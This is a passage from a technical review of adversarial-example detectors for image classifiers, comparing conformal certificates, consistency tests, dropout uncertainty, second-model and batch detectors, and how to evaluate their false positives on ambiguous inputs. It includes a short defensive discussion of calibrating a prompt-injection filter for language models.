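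1. Collect benign images from the source that the classifier will serve. They used 1,000, and the images don't need labels.
2. Alter each image in six mild ways, and record √2 times the largest logit change. By the earlier inequality, none of these alterations can change the label of an image whose margin exceeds its recorded number.
3. Choose an error level, such as 5%. Sort the 1,000 numbers and take the 951st smallest as the threshold (1,001 × 0.95, rounded up).
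4. Certify a new image as stable if its margin is above the threshold.

The method is a form of conformal prediction, which sets limits by ranking new cases among old ones. A certified image can change label only if its number is above the threshold. A new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance of this is at most 50 in 1,001, or just under 5%. The classifier only has to run once on the new image, because the method doesn't require altering it.

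Over 84 runs at the 5% level, the method certified 23.2% of images on average, and the guarantee held in every run. About 0.02% of all images were certified and then changed label. The classifier was right on 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the others.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it limits the share of *all* images that are certified and change label, not the share of certified images that do so. With 23.2% of images certified, more than a fifth of the certified images could change label without breaking a 5% limit. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks had only 1.2% of images certified, so they couldn't have broken the limit even if every certified image had changed label. The measured rate of roughly one label change per thousand certified images is better evidence than the lack of violations.

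The share of images that qualify depends on the classifier and the data. With vision transformers, the method certified 63.5% of the larger STL-10 photographs. Where it certifies 1.2%, it provides little information about most alarms.

These results suggest that a detector should treat a change of label as stronger evidence of an attack when the original margin was above the threshold, because ambiguity is then an unlikely explanation. Below the threshold, either ambiguity or an attack could explain the change. But the 84 runs contained no attacks, so using the margin to detect them needs to be tested separately.

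Using the certificate to decide which images can skip the consistency test would be a mistake, because the attacks that most need testing could then skip it. A confident PGD example can have a margin above the threshold, and the guarantee doesn't cover it because attacked images don't come from the same distribution as the benign images used to set the threshold.

### What a consistency test adds on clean images

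The consistency test is hardly worth running to find the classifier's mistakes on unaltered images. Kalita and Singh trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from softmax confidence and the margin. Adding the share of alterations that left the label unchanged raised the model's AUROC by 0.001, and also adding the change in confidence lowered it by 0.001. Their combined consistency score also did worse than confidence alone for all 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset.

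The label stability test did no better on confident mistakes, where it might have been most useful. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, it separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.508, which is practically chance. The margin had an AUROC of 0.773.

Kalita and Singh account for this by proving that a consistency test can improve on the original scores only if correctly and incorrectly classified images with the same scores respond differently to the alterations. The two groups respond almost alike when the images are clean, but differently when noise has been added, because blurring removes some of the noise that misled the classifier. For four kinds of noise, a consistency score based only on blur had an AUROC of 0.878 for finding errors, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

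Even this advantage is hard to use in a combined detector. Adding consistency to confidence raised AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the model's training included labeled examples of the same noise, but by 0.002 when it trained only on other families of corruption, such as blur and weather.

### Adjusting the test to the input

A detector can also apply a weaker test to uncertain inputs. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. Its detector runs the classifier once as normal and again with a random selection of its weights switched off, then adds up the changes in the class probabilities, as feature squeezing does. It switches off more weights when the first answer is more confident.

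They justify this with a formula for how much random noise a prediction can tolerate:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Probabilities of 50.4% and 41.3% give a tolerance of 0.11σ. Probabilities of 98% and 1% give 2.19σ, about 19 times as much. (Strictly, the formula applies to the shares of noisy copies that the classifier puts in each class, so with ordinary softmax probabilities it is only a guide.)

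A single noise level works badly. When Samavatian and colleagues injected errors into the network VGG16 at a fixed rate, rates below 50% caught very few attacks, while a rate of 100% caught many but flagged 80% of benign images. Matching the rate to the network's confidence gave high detection with few false positives.

On VGG16, the full detector and feature squeezing both flagged 6% of benign images, so they are easy to compare. The table shows four versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, each targeting the class after the true one in an ordered list.

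| What the attack minimizes | Confidence setting | Average confidence | Caught by DNNShield | Caught by feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 5 | 92.9% | 67% | 100% |
| Largest change to a pixel value | 5 | 94.7% | 83% | 91% |
| Euclidean distance | 10 | 100.0% | 91% | 84% |
| Euclidean distance | 70 | 100.0% | 84% | 6% |

DNNShield was far better against the most confident attack and worse against the two least confident ones. One would expect this if treating uncertain inputs more gently also lets some uncertain attacks through, but the attacks differ in other ways too, so the table can't prove it. When the attacker aimed for the least likely class instead, DNNShield caught between 93% and 100% of examples on VGG16, whatever their confidence.

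Samavatian and colleagues plot detection rate against the attack's confidence, and their detector's rate stays high while rival detectors' rates fall steeply. For benign images, they report a single false-positive rate for each network, 6%. If most of the false positives were still low-confidence images, the adjustment would have helped with near ties less than the overall rate suggests.

A more recent detector, Falcon, learns how much noise to add to each image. Shen, Bi and colleagues presented it in February 2026 in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*. One neural network compresses and rebuilds the image, and Falcon uses whatever the rebuilt version lacks as its noise pattern. This is mostly fine detail around edges and textures, where adversarial alterations also tend to occur. A second network sets the noise strength from this pattern. Its training rewards strong noise but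 penalizes a large difference between the noisy image and the original.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a soccer ball. The attacked version changed label at a noise strength of 0.1, but the original kept its label until 2.45, so any strength in between separates the two. A benign image whose top two labels are nearly tied might change label at 0.2, and noise strong enough to expose most attacks would then change its label too.

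Falcon has no direct way to detect a small margin between the top classes. Its two networks are trained without the classifier and take only the image as input, so a photograph with nearly tied classes gets the same noise as a confidently classified one with similar texture. The final score is a measure of how much the class scores change, plus 1 if the label changes. With the paper's suggested threshold of 0.5, every label change raises an alarm, however small the original margin was.

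With false positives fixed at 5%, the detector caught 89% to 94% of examples from ten attacks on ImageNet, while feature squeezing caught 17% to 65%. On six commercial image-recognition services it caught 78% to 96%, but each test began with only 100 benign photographs, so a 5% false-positive rate is five images. The results are broken down by attack and dataset, not by confidence, so they don't show whether near ties account for most of the false alarms.

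Shen and colleagues also compared label changes with score changes on the same images. Against PGD, score changes had an AUROC of 1.00 and label changes had 0.85. Against Carlini-Wagner, label changes did better, with 0.94 compared to 0.89 for score changes. Adding the two signals gave 0.99 against PGD and 0.96 against Carlini-Wagner, so a detector that must handle both attacks benefits from using both signals.

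### Sending near ties to a slower check

A detector can accept or flag the clear cases straight away and send the near ties to a person or a slower test.

DNNShield does something similar when the noisy run changes the probabilities by a moderate amount. More than about 80% of inputs get a decision after one noisy run. For the rest, the detector repeats the run with fresh noise and averages the results, up to a limit of four or eight runs. If the average is still in the middle range, it accepts the input as benign. Accepting these inputs keeps false positives down but gives an attacker a reason to aim for that range. An operator guarding a building would probably prefer to refuse inputs that remain undecided.

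The time needed for human review grows in proportion to the number of near ties, not the number of attacks. A service that receives 10,000 benign photographs a day and uses Zhang and colleagues' detector with ViT-B/16 would send 360 of them to a reviewer at an attack size of 0.1. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take three hours. At an attack size of 1.0, the service would send 2,660, which would take about 22 hours. An attacker could lengthen the queue by submitting many ambiguous pictures that contain no attack.

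Running Kalita and Singh's seven-run consistency test on only the tenth of images with the smallest margins would reduce the average to 1.6 runs per image. But the test would never examine attacks with large margins, and for the benign images it did examine, it would mostly repeat what the margin already showed.

A second check is more useful if it draws on different information. A person who sees a zebra labeled "horse" will notice the mismatch, whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it. A detector that uses internal activations might also help. Neither can settle every case, because even people can't clearly label some photographs. A system that has to act within a fraction of a second, such as a car, also can't wait for a reviewer.

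### Detectors with only two classes

Some classifiers, such as a filter that labels prompts to a language model "attack" or "benign", have only two classes. Inspecting the top two is then pointless because both classes are always on the list, and a membership rule with *k* = 2 would accept everything.

The only thing left to measure is how far the score is from the threshold. If *s* is the attack logit minus the benign logit, softmax gives an attack probability of:

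p = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*s*)

A threshold of 50% corresponds to *s* = 0, so the distance from the threshold is the ordinary margin. If the operator raises the threshold to 90% to reduce false alarms, the boundary moves to *s* = 2.2. A prompt with an attack probability of 88% has *s* = 1.99, so it is now a near tie despite its high probability. Raising the threshold therefore changes which prompts are borderline but doesn't necessarily reduce their number.

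A harmless prompt can be borderline because its wording resembles an attack. For example, a student might ask how prompt-injection attacks work, or paste in an article that quotes one. If a slight rewording changes the filter's answer, the operator learns only that the prompt is close to the threshold, which was already clear from the score.

The score is also misleading if attacks are much rarer in use than in training. Suppose half the training prompts were attacks, but only one in a thousand real prompts is. Even if the filter's probabilities were accurate for the training mix, a prompt scored at 95% would have about a 1.9% chance of being an attack in use. Adding the change in the prior log-odds of an attack to *s* corrects for this. Here, that means subtracting 6.9. With two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold.

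Kalita and Singh applied the same kind of correction to classifiers of retinal scans, whose training data contained few examples of some diseases. The share of cases that the classifiers recognized rose from 14% to 53% for one of these diseases. Kalita and Singh used the true class proportions of the test set, which the operator of a prompt filter would have to estimate.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is hard to apply to prompts because it requires a limit on the size of the attack. For images, the distance between pixel values is a reasonable measure of that size, but an attacker can rewrite a whole sentence without changing its purpose.

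The conformal method is a better fit in principle, although Kalita and Singh tested it only on images. An operator could take 999 benign prompts, reword each one in several harmless ways and record each prompt's largest change in *s*. Suppose the 950th smallest of these numbers is 1.2. With the threshold at 90%, rewording would seldom change the answer for prompts scored below 73% or above 97%, and those in between would need a second look. The calibration set would need roughly the same proportion of borderline prompts as real users send, because a set of very plain prompts could make the filter look more stable than it is.

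## Can other measures of uncertainty tell an ambiguous input from an attacked one?

A near tie can come from an ambiguous picture or from a classifier that has seen too few similar pictures, and the margin doesn't indicate which. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can't settle which of two terrier breeds an unclear photograph shows.

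*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) starts from the hypothesis that attacks push images into regions where the classifier had no training data. If this is right, attacked images should have high model uncertainty, while benign near ties should mostly have high input uncertainty, and this difference could help a detector tell them apart.

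### Entropy and mutual information

Comparing class scores from several models can separate input uncertainty from model uncertainty, which a single list of scores can't do. If a picture fits two classes, every well-trained model should give those classes similar scores. If it resembles nothing in the training data, the models may give confident but conflicting answers.

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread after averaging over the models. If p̄_i is the average probability of class *i*, then:

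H(p̄) = −Σ p̄_i log₂ p̄_i

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual models. With *T* models, where p_t is the list of probabilities from model *t*:

I = H(p̄) − (1/*T*) Σ_t H(p_t)

The table applies both formulas to two models and two classes.

| Model A | Model B | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
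| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average probabilities are 50-50 in the first three rows, so the predictive entropy is the same. Mutual information is zero when both models give 50-50, and highest when each model is certain of a different class. When the models give 60-40 and 40-60, their top labels disagree but mutual information is still close to zero. A detector based on mutual information would accept this near tie, but one that compared the top labels would flag it.

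The last row could be a successful attack that fools both models. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the models' average entropy, which is never negative, so it can't exceed predictive entropy. If an attack makes every model confident in the same wrong class, both measures are low and neither detects it.

### What dropout captures and misses

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Smith and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout, which Braunegg and colleagues also used in their test for printed patches. This technique runs one network repeatedly, switching off different units at random each time, and treats the runs as separate models. Some detectors measure the variance of the class probabilities across the runs. Smith and Gal show that this variance is approximately proportional to mutual information, which may explain why measuring it often works.

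They tested ambiguous images separately, blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produces two faint, overlaid digits, which look unlike the training data. Blending compressed versions of the digits and decoding the result produces a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information rose for the overlaid digits and stayed roughly flat for the plausible ones. The same difference appeared in midpoints between 3,000 random digits of different classes.

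This supports the idea that mutual information is insensitive to ordinary ambiguity, at least for autoencoder-generated digits. But neither group contained attacked images, so the experiment didn't measure detection.

Smith and Gal tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained the end of a ResNet with dropout and ran each image through it 20 times. The benign set included ordinary test photographs and copies with random noise. The table gives the AUROC for successful attacks at the smaller of two limits. The momentum iterative method changes the basic iterative method so that each step keeps some of the previous steps' direction.

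| Attack | Entropy, one ordinary run | Entropy, 20 dropout runs | Mutual information, 20 dropout runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.293 | 0.062 | 0.733 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.319 | 0.041 | 0.669 |
| FGSM | 0.490 | 0.465 | 0.497 |

Mutual information was the only one of the three that beat chance against the iterative attacks, and it failed against FGSM. Smith and Gal suggest that the dataset contained many ambiguous photographs, which raised the entropy of the benign set. They didn't count those photographs or report results for them separately. The attacks also made the network more confident, which could explain the low AUROCs even if the photographs weren't unusually ambiguous.

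Treating *low* entropy as a sign of attack would have given an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 against the two iterative attacks, well above that of mutual information. Like a rule based on softmax confidence, this rule would fail against attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

Dropout also misses some model uncertainty. When Smith and Gal mapped a digit classifier's responses to generated images, they found "holes" where the images were nonsense but the network was confident in every run. For example, it classified one meaningless shape as a 2. This is probably because dropout produces variations on a single trained network, which are too similar to represent all the networks that would fit the training data. In the cat and dog test, the runs shared all the earlier layers, so an attack that misled those layers could affect every run.

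Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, filled some of the holes. Smith and Gal showed this only on the map of generated digits and didn't test whether it improved detection.

### Closeness to the predicted class

In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) looked for a measure that would still work when an attack produced a confident error. As they strengthened the basic iterative attack on a sample image, uncertainty peaked around where the label changed, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong class.

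Their closeness score comes from a second, small network that takes the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer as input. They trained it on activations from clean, noisy and attacked images, each labelled with the original image's correct class. The score is the probability this network gives the classifier's predicted class. If an attack makes the classifier label a zebra as a horse, but the activations still resemble those of other attacked zebras, the score for horse will be low.

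They also use 50 dropout runs to split uncertainty into input uncertainty and model uncertainty. If *p* is a class's probability in one run, input uncertainty is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the runs, and model uncertainty is the variance of *p*. They then average both over the classes. The last column of the table comes from a logistic regression that combines these scores with closeness, entropy and the ratio of model to input uncertainty. All the figures are AUROCs, and the limits are fractions of the full pixel range.

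| Images and attack | Model uncertainty | Input uncertainty | Closeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic iterative, limit 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, basic iterative, limit 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, basic iterative, limit 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool, limit 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, limit 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

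Closeness was most useful against the attacks that model uncertainty detected least well. On MNIST, raising the attack limit from 0.12 to 0.30 cut the AUROC of model uncertainty from 0.93 to 0.60 but raised that of closeness from 0.77 to 0.98. Closeness may have done so well partly because the second network was trained on the same kind of attack. Tuna and colleagues say closeness did worse at the lower limit because many of those attacks failed to change the label, so the two networks usually agreed.

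Input uncertainty is supposed to measure ambiguity, but it detected the basic iterative attack slightly better than model uncertainty did, which is less encouraging for telling ambiguous images from attacked ones. Under dropout, many of those attacked images therefore looked like benign images that fit two classes. Model uncertainty did better against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, by 0.06 and 0.08, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty may be more useful against attacks that stop near the decision boundary.

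Tuna and colleagues didn't test ambiguous benign inputs separately. Their benign set contained only images that the classifier had originally labeled correctly, plus noisy copies of them. This left out the mislabeled images, many of which probably had small margins.

### Comparing the label with a second model's confidence

A more recent detector uses a second complete classifier instead of repeated runs of the first. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, call it the Prediction Inconsistency Detector, or PID. If the protected classifier gives an image the label *y*, and g_y is the probability that the second model gives to *y*, the score is:

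PID score = 1 − g_y

The detector flags an image if the score exceeds a threshold. It doesn't use the protected classifier's confidence, so an attack can't avoid detection just by raising that confidence.

The second model has to differ enough from the protected one that an attack on one doesn't fool both. When Han and colleagues attacked VGG19, a convolutional network, with PGD, another ordinary convolutional network also gave high confidence to the wrong labels. A vision transformer gave those labels low confidence, so the researchers used one, ViT-L/16, in the main tests.

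The table averages the AUROC over ten attack settings. Han and colleagues don't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but the AUROC sets a lower limit on it. At a 5% false-positive rate, every missed attack ranks below the 5% of benign images that the detector flags, so if recall is *r*, the AUROC is at most 1 − 0.05 × (1 − *r*). The third column gives the lowest average recall that this formula allows for the reported AUROC.

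| Protected classifier | PID, average AUROC | Lowest possible recall at 5% false positives | Feature squeezing, average AUROC | PID when the attack targets both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 86% | 0.824 | 0.581 |
| VGG19 after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 86% | 0.638 | 0.872 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.983 | 66% | 0.761 | 0.793 |
| ResNet-50 after adversarial training, ImageNet | 0.968 | 36% | 0.673 | 0.860 |

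The true recall could be much higher than these lower limits, but at a 1% false positive rate, the ImageNet AUROCs don't guarantee any detections. Detection was also much weaker when the attacker knew about both models, particularly on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training.

The examples below show that a benign near tie can get a high PID score even if the two models agree. The fruit picture's probability comes from Liang and colleagues' GoogLeNet test, and the other probabilities are invented. The last column gives the protected classifier's confidence in a label minus the second model's confidence in the same label, which is one of three other scores that Han and colleagues tested.

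| Image | Protected classifier | Second model | PID score | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign fruit picture | Pineapple 19.55% | Pineapple 19.55% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Benign laptop | Laptop 50%, notebook computer 49% | Notebook computer 53%, laptop 46% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Attacked zebra | Horse 50%, zebra 48% | Zebra 96%, horse 2% | 0.98 | 0.48 |

For the fruit picture, both models predict the same label with the same confidence, so mutual information would be zero if their other probabilities also matched. Its PID score is still 0.80 because the second model spreads most of the probability over other classes. The laptop has a lower score, even though the two models predict different labels for it.

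A threshold of 0.9 would classify all three images correctly, but Han and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from benign images, for instance to allow a 5% false-positive rate. If the second model is confident about most benign images, that threshold could be well below 0.5, and the detector would flag both the fruit picture and the laptop. If 50 of 1,000 benign images are near ties, a detector that flags those 50 and no other benign images meets the 5% target, even though it is wrong about every benign near tie.

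PID has a higher average AUROC than the difference in confidence, but it could still be worse for benign images that both models find hard to classify. In Han and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, PID averaged 0.993, while the difference in confidence averaged 0.986 with ordinary training and 0.967 with adversarial training. However, the difference in confidence gives the fruit picture a score of zero, so almost any useful threshold would accept the picture.

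A second model that differs more from the protected one is harder to fool with the same attack, but it may also disagree more often about ambiguous pictures. A weaker second model also adds errors. With CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, as the second model, the average AUROC for the ordinary ImageNet classifier fell from 0.983 to 0.953. Han and colleagues attribute CLIP's weaker results to its lower accuracy on benign images, which raises the false-positive rate.

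The PID experiments didn't test ambiguous benign images separately, and the protected classifier had labeled all the images correctly before the attacks. In use, PID would also receive benign images that the protected classifier mislabels, and a better second model would often give those wrong labels low confidence. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) did test misclassified benign images separately. Its detector looks for a mismatch between an image and its assigned label, so it can also flag ordinary mistakes, and the paper notes that other adversarial detectors commonly do the same.

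### Testing a batch instead of one input

Another approach, used in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is to compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. The method measures how widely the images are spread in the activations just before the classifier's final layer, and how each image's activations there vary when random noise is added to the image.

The spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images. Similarity is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for very different ones. If the average similarity is 0.3 in the reference set and 0.1 in the batch, the spreads are 0.7 and 0.9. The first statistic is the squared difference between the spreads, 0.04. The second compares the patterns of variation under noise, and USAD combines both statistics into one score.

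To set the threshold, USAD pools the reference images and the batch, repeatedly splits them at random, and recalculates the score for each split. It flags the batch if the original score is higher than 95% of the scores from the random splits. If the batch and the reference set come from the same source, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 5%.

Benign near ties don't undermine this guarantee if the reference set contains them in the usual proportion, because USAD requires only that the batch as a whole resemble ordinary traffic. But a user who submits 50 photographs of similar terriers could trigger an alarm because such a batch may have an unusual spread. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in the inputs can trigger alarms. They tested one such change and could still easily distinguish the affected batches from adversarial ones, but they didn't test batches of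 ambiguous images separately.

Against PGD with a limit of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of only ten attacked images, while the best earlier method in that comparison flagged 75.2%. When the attacker also tried to reduce USAD's score, it still flagged 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. Detection was harder when a batch mixed attacked and clean images:

| Attacked images in a batch of 50 | Batches flagged by USAD | Batches flagged by spread alone |
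|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 77.8% |
| 0 | 3.8% | 6.0% |

Spread alone detected more of the mixed batches than the combined score did, but it was much easier to evade. An attack designed to reduce spread cut the statistic's detection rate for batches of ten from 100% to 18.6%.

USAD is therefore poorly suited to rare attacks. If one image in a thousand is an attack, about 95% of batches of 50 contain none, and most of the others contain only one. A service that receives 10,000 benign photographs a day would process 200 batches and could expect up to ten false alarms. Reviewing every image in the flagged batches would mean checking up to 500 photographs a day. Larger batches make a small proportion of attacks easier to detect, but the operator has to wait longer for a decision.

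The method also needs access to the classifier's internal activations and a clean reference set that matches the images the classifier will receive in use. Its guarantee applies to whole batches, so an alarm doesn't identify which images are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much each contributed to the score, or running a single-image detector on the flagged batch. Neither step has the 5% guarantee, and a detector that uses class scores could again mistake benign near ties for attacks.

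## How should a claimed reduction in errors be tested?

A fair test would run a top-*k* or margin rule and a plain comparison of top labels on the same images, with both rules set to flag the same share of benign inputs. The rule that then catches more attacks is better. If those shares differ, a permissive rule such as the membership rule can look like an improvement just because it flags fewer images.

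The membership and label rules have no threshold to adjust, so the experimenter has to strengthen each rule's filter until the rule flags, say, 2% of benign images. The membership rule will end up with the stronger filter because it tolerates more label changes. The test then shows whether the extra strength undoes enough attacks to make up for those the rule lets through. For a margin rule, the experimenter can instead adjust the margin at which a label change starts to count.

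### Setting the threshold on benign data

The threshold must be set on different images from those used to measure errors, because a threshold chosen on the test images will look better on them than on new ones. *A Few Large Shifts*, whose detector looks for unusual changes between a network's layers, uses 40,000 benign CIFAR-10 images to train the detector. It uses three separate sets of 5,000 to put the detector's two scores on a common scale, set the threshold and measure the false-positive rate, respectively. The threshold comes from the same ranking rule as Kalita and Singh's certificate. With a target false-positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged 279 of the last 5,000 images, or 5.58% (95% interval 4.98% to 6.25%).

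A threshold set on few images can miss its target by a lot. The paper drew 100 random calibration sets of each size, again with a target of 5%:

| Benign images setting the threshold | Average false-positive rate | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Rate exceeded by 1 threshold in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 | 6.20% |
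| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 | 5.76% |

If each rule gets its threshold from 100 images, a difference of two percentage points between the rules could easily be due to chance. Using the same calibration images for both rules would help, but less than using more images.

### Reporting errors by margin

The data in the table below are invented. A label rule and a top-three membership rule each flag 2% of the same 10,000 benign images, and both are tested on the same 1,000 successful attacks. Margins are in logits and are computed on the submitted image before filtering.

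| Margin | Benign images | False positives, label rule | False positives, top-three rule | Attacks | Missed, label rule | Missed, top-three rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 500 | 150 | 60 | 400 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 1,500 | 36 | 80 | 200 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 to 5 | 3,000 | 10 | 40 | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| Above 5 | 5,000 | 4 | 20 | 250 | 35 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 220 |

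The label rule flags only 2% of benign images overall, but it flags 30% of those in the band with the smallest margins. That band contains 5% of the benign images and 75% of the false positives. It also contains 40 of the 100 missed attacks, so it accounts for 190 of the label rule's 300 errors.

In this hypothetical example, the top-three rule cuts the false-positive rate in the smallest band from 30% to 12%, but it misses 40% of the attacks in that band, compared with 10% for the label rule. Its stronger filter also flags more benign images in every other band, and overall it catches 78% of attacks, compared with 90% for the label rule. If a paper reported only the drop in false positives in the smallest band, the top-three rule would look like a clear success. Real results could favor the top-three rule, since nobody seems to have run this comparison.

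The experimenter should choose the bands before seeing the results. Fixed cutoffs like those in the table won't suit every network, but Kalita and Singh's ten equal groups avoid this problem. It would also help to sort the attacks a second time by the margin of the original image, because that margin shows whether the picture was ambiguous before the attack. The attacked image's margin mostly reflects how far the attacker went past the class boundary.

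The smallest band needs many benign images for a precise estimate of its false-positive rate. With 500 images and a false-positive rate of 30%, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 34%. A test with 1,000 benign images in total would put about 50 in that band, and the interval would widen to between 17% and 43%. Reusing the same images against several attacks, as Liang and colleagues did, doesn't narrow the interval.

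Kalita and Singh's study is a good example to follow for the rest of the analysis. They scored the same images with each method, then resampled the networks, the runs and the images to get an interval for the difference. On unaltered images, their consistency score had an AUROC 0.057 lower than softmax confidence, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.073 for the gap. They also wrote down five predictions before running the attacks, so readers can see which two didn't fully hold.

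An operator could also set a separate threshold for each band, so that only 2% of benign near ties raise an alarm. However, attacks that stop just past the boundary fall in the same band, and a more lenient threshold there would let more of them through.

### Is it an error to flag a mislabeled benign image?

Many benign images with very small margins have the wrong label, so the results in that band depend on how the test counts them. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, counted them both ways. Their detector compares an image's early activations with those of training images, and flags the image if too many of the nearest training images belong to a class other than the predicted one. They set the threshold using 750 unaltered test images, which they excluded from the evaluation.

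On MNIST, the detector flagged 1.97% of benign images. Excluding the images that the classifier mislabeled cut the rate to 0.98%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the same step cut the rate from 10.02% to 6.04%.

The detector was much more likely to flag the classifier's mistakes than its correct answers. The classifier was right on 94.76% of SVHN images, so about 52 of every 1,000 benign images had the wrong label. The detector flagged about 40 of those 52, or 76%, and about 60 of the other 948, or 6%. On MNIST, it flagged about 75% of the mistakes and about 1% of the correct answers.

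A consistency detector may not distinguish right from wrong predictions with the same margin, since mild alterations moved the logits about equally for both in Kalita and Singh's tests. Zizzo and colleagues don't break their results down by margin, so some of their detector's apparent ability to find mistakes could come from small margins.

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, built one detector for both attacks and ordinary mistakes. It flips an image left to right and flags it if the class probabilities change too much, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.966 for untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples. For ordinary mistakes it was 0.852, barely above the 0.842 of softmax confidence. When a prediction counted as wrong only if the correct class was outside the top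 five, the AUROC for ordinary mistakes fell to 0.823 for the detector and 0.806 for softmax confidence. A single score for both kinds of error would not have shown how much weaker the detector was at finding ordinary mistakes.

Whether it is an error to flag a benign input that the classifier mislabeled depends on how the flag is used. A hospital that sends flagged scans to a doctor would probably want to catch the wrong label, but a service that suspends users for submitting attacks would be punishing someone for the classifier's mistake. The simplest solution is to report separate rates for attacks, mislabeled benign inputs and correctly labeled benign inputs, so that operators can combine the ones that matter to them. Leaving mislabeled images out of the test is worse, because it also removes many of the near ties between labels.

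### How common are attacks?

Liang and colleagues' detector had a recall of 95.00% and a false-positive rate of 2.13%. Its precision was 97.81%, but half of the test inputs were attacks. If *a* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *aR* / (*aR* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

The table applies this to 100,000 inputs, with the detector's error rates unchanged.

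| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 1,064 | 97.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 1,914 | 83.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 2,106 | 31.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 2,125 | 4.3% |

When one input in 1,000 is an attack, about 96 alarms in 100 are false. A new rule that halved the false-positive rate without missing any more attacks would spare reviewers more than 1,000 false alarms, but precision would rise only to about 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a twentieth of its original value.

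The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are. *A Few Large Shifts* measures the accuracy of the classifier and detector together. Together they succeed on a benign input if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector accepts it, and on an attack if the detector flags it or the classifier still labels it correctly.

When one input in 100 was an FGSM attack with a limit of 8/255, a threshold with 1% false positives gave an overall accuracy of 91.57%, and one with 10% false positives gave 84.73%. When half the inputs were attacks, the 10% threshold was more accurate, at 90.93% against 81.60%. These figures count every error equally, but in practice some errors usually do more harm than others. A test should therefore report recall and the false-positive rate separately, so that operators can apply their own attack rate and weight each kind of error by the harm it does.

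### Thresholds that stop fitting the data

A threshold set on one kind of benign image can produce more false positives than intended on another. In *A Few Large Shifts*, a threshold set for 5% false positives flagged 4.77% of benign images with random noise of 4/255 and 4.46% with noise of 8/255. At 32/255 it flagged 17.51%, even though the test excluded images whose label the noise had changed. A threshold set for 1% exceeded its target by a larger factor at that noise level, flagging 12.38%.

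Near ties probably weren't the main cause, because dropping the images whose labels changed would have removed many of them. Grouping the false positives by margin would help to check this. If near ties were responsible, most of the increase would be in the group with the smallest margins, whereas a general shift in the detector's scores would increase false positives in every group.

In a second test, the paper altered benign images in five ways. For each alteration, it measured the false-positive rate with the old threshold, then set a new threshold using images altered in the same way.

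| Alteration | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
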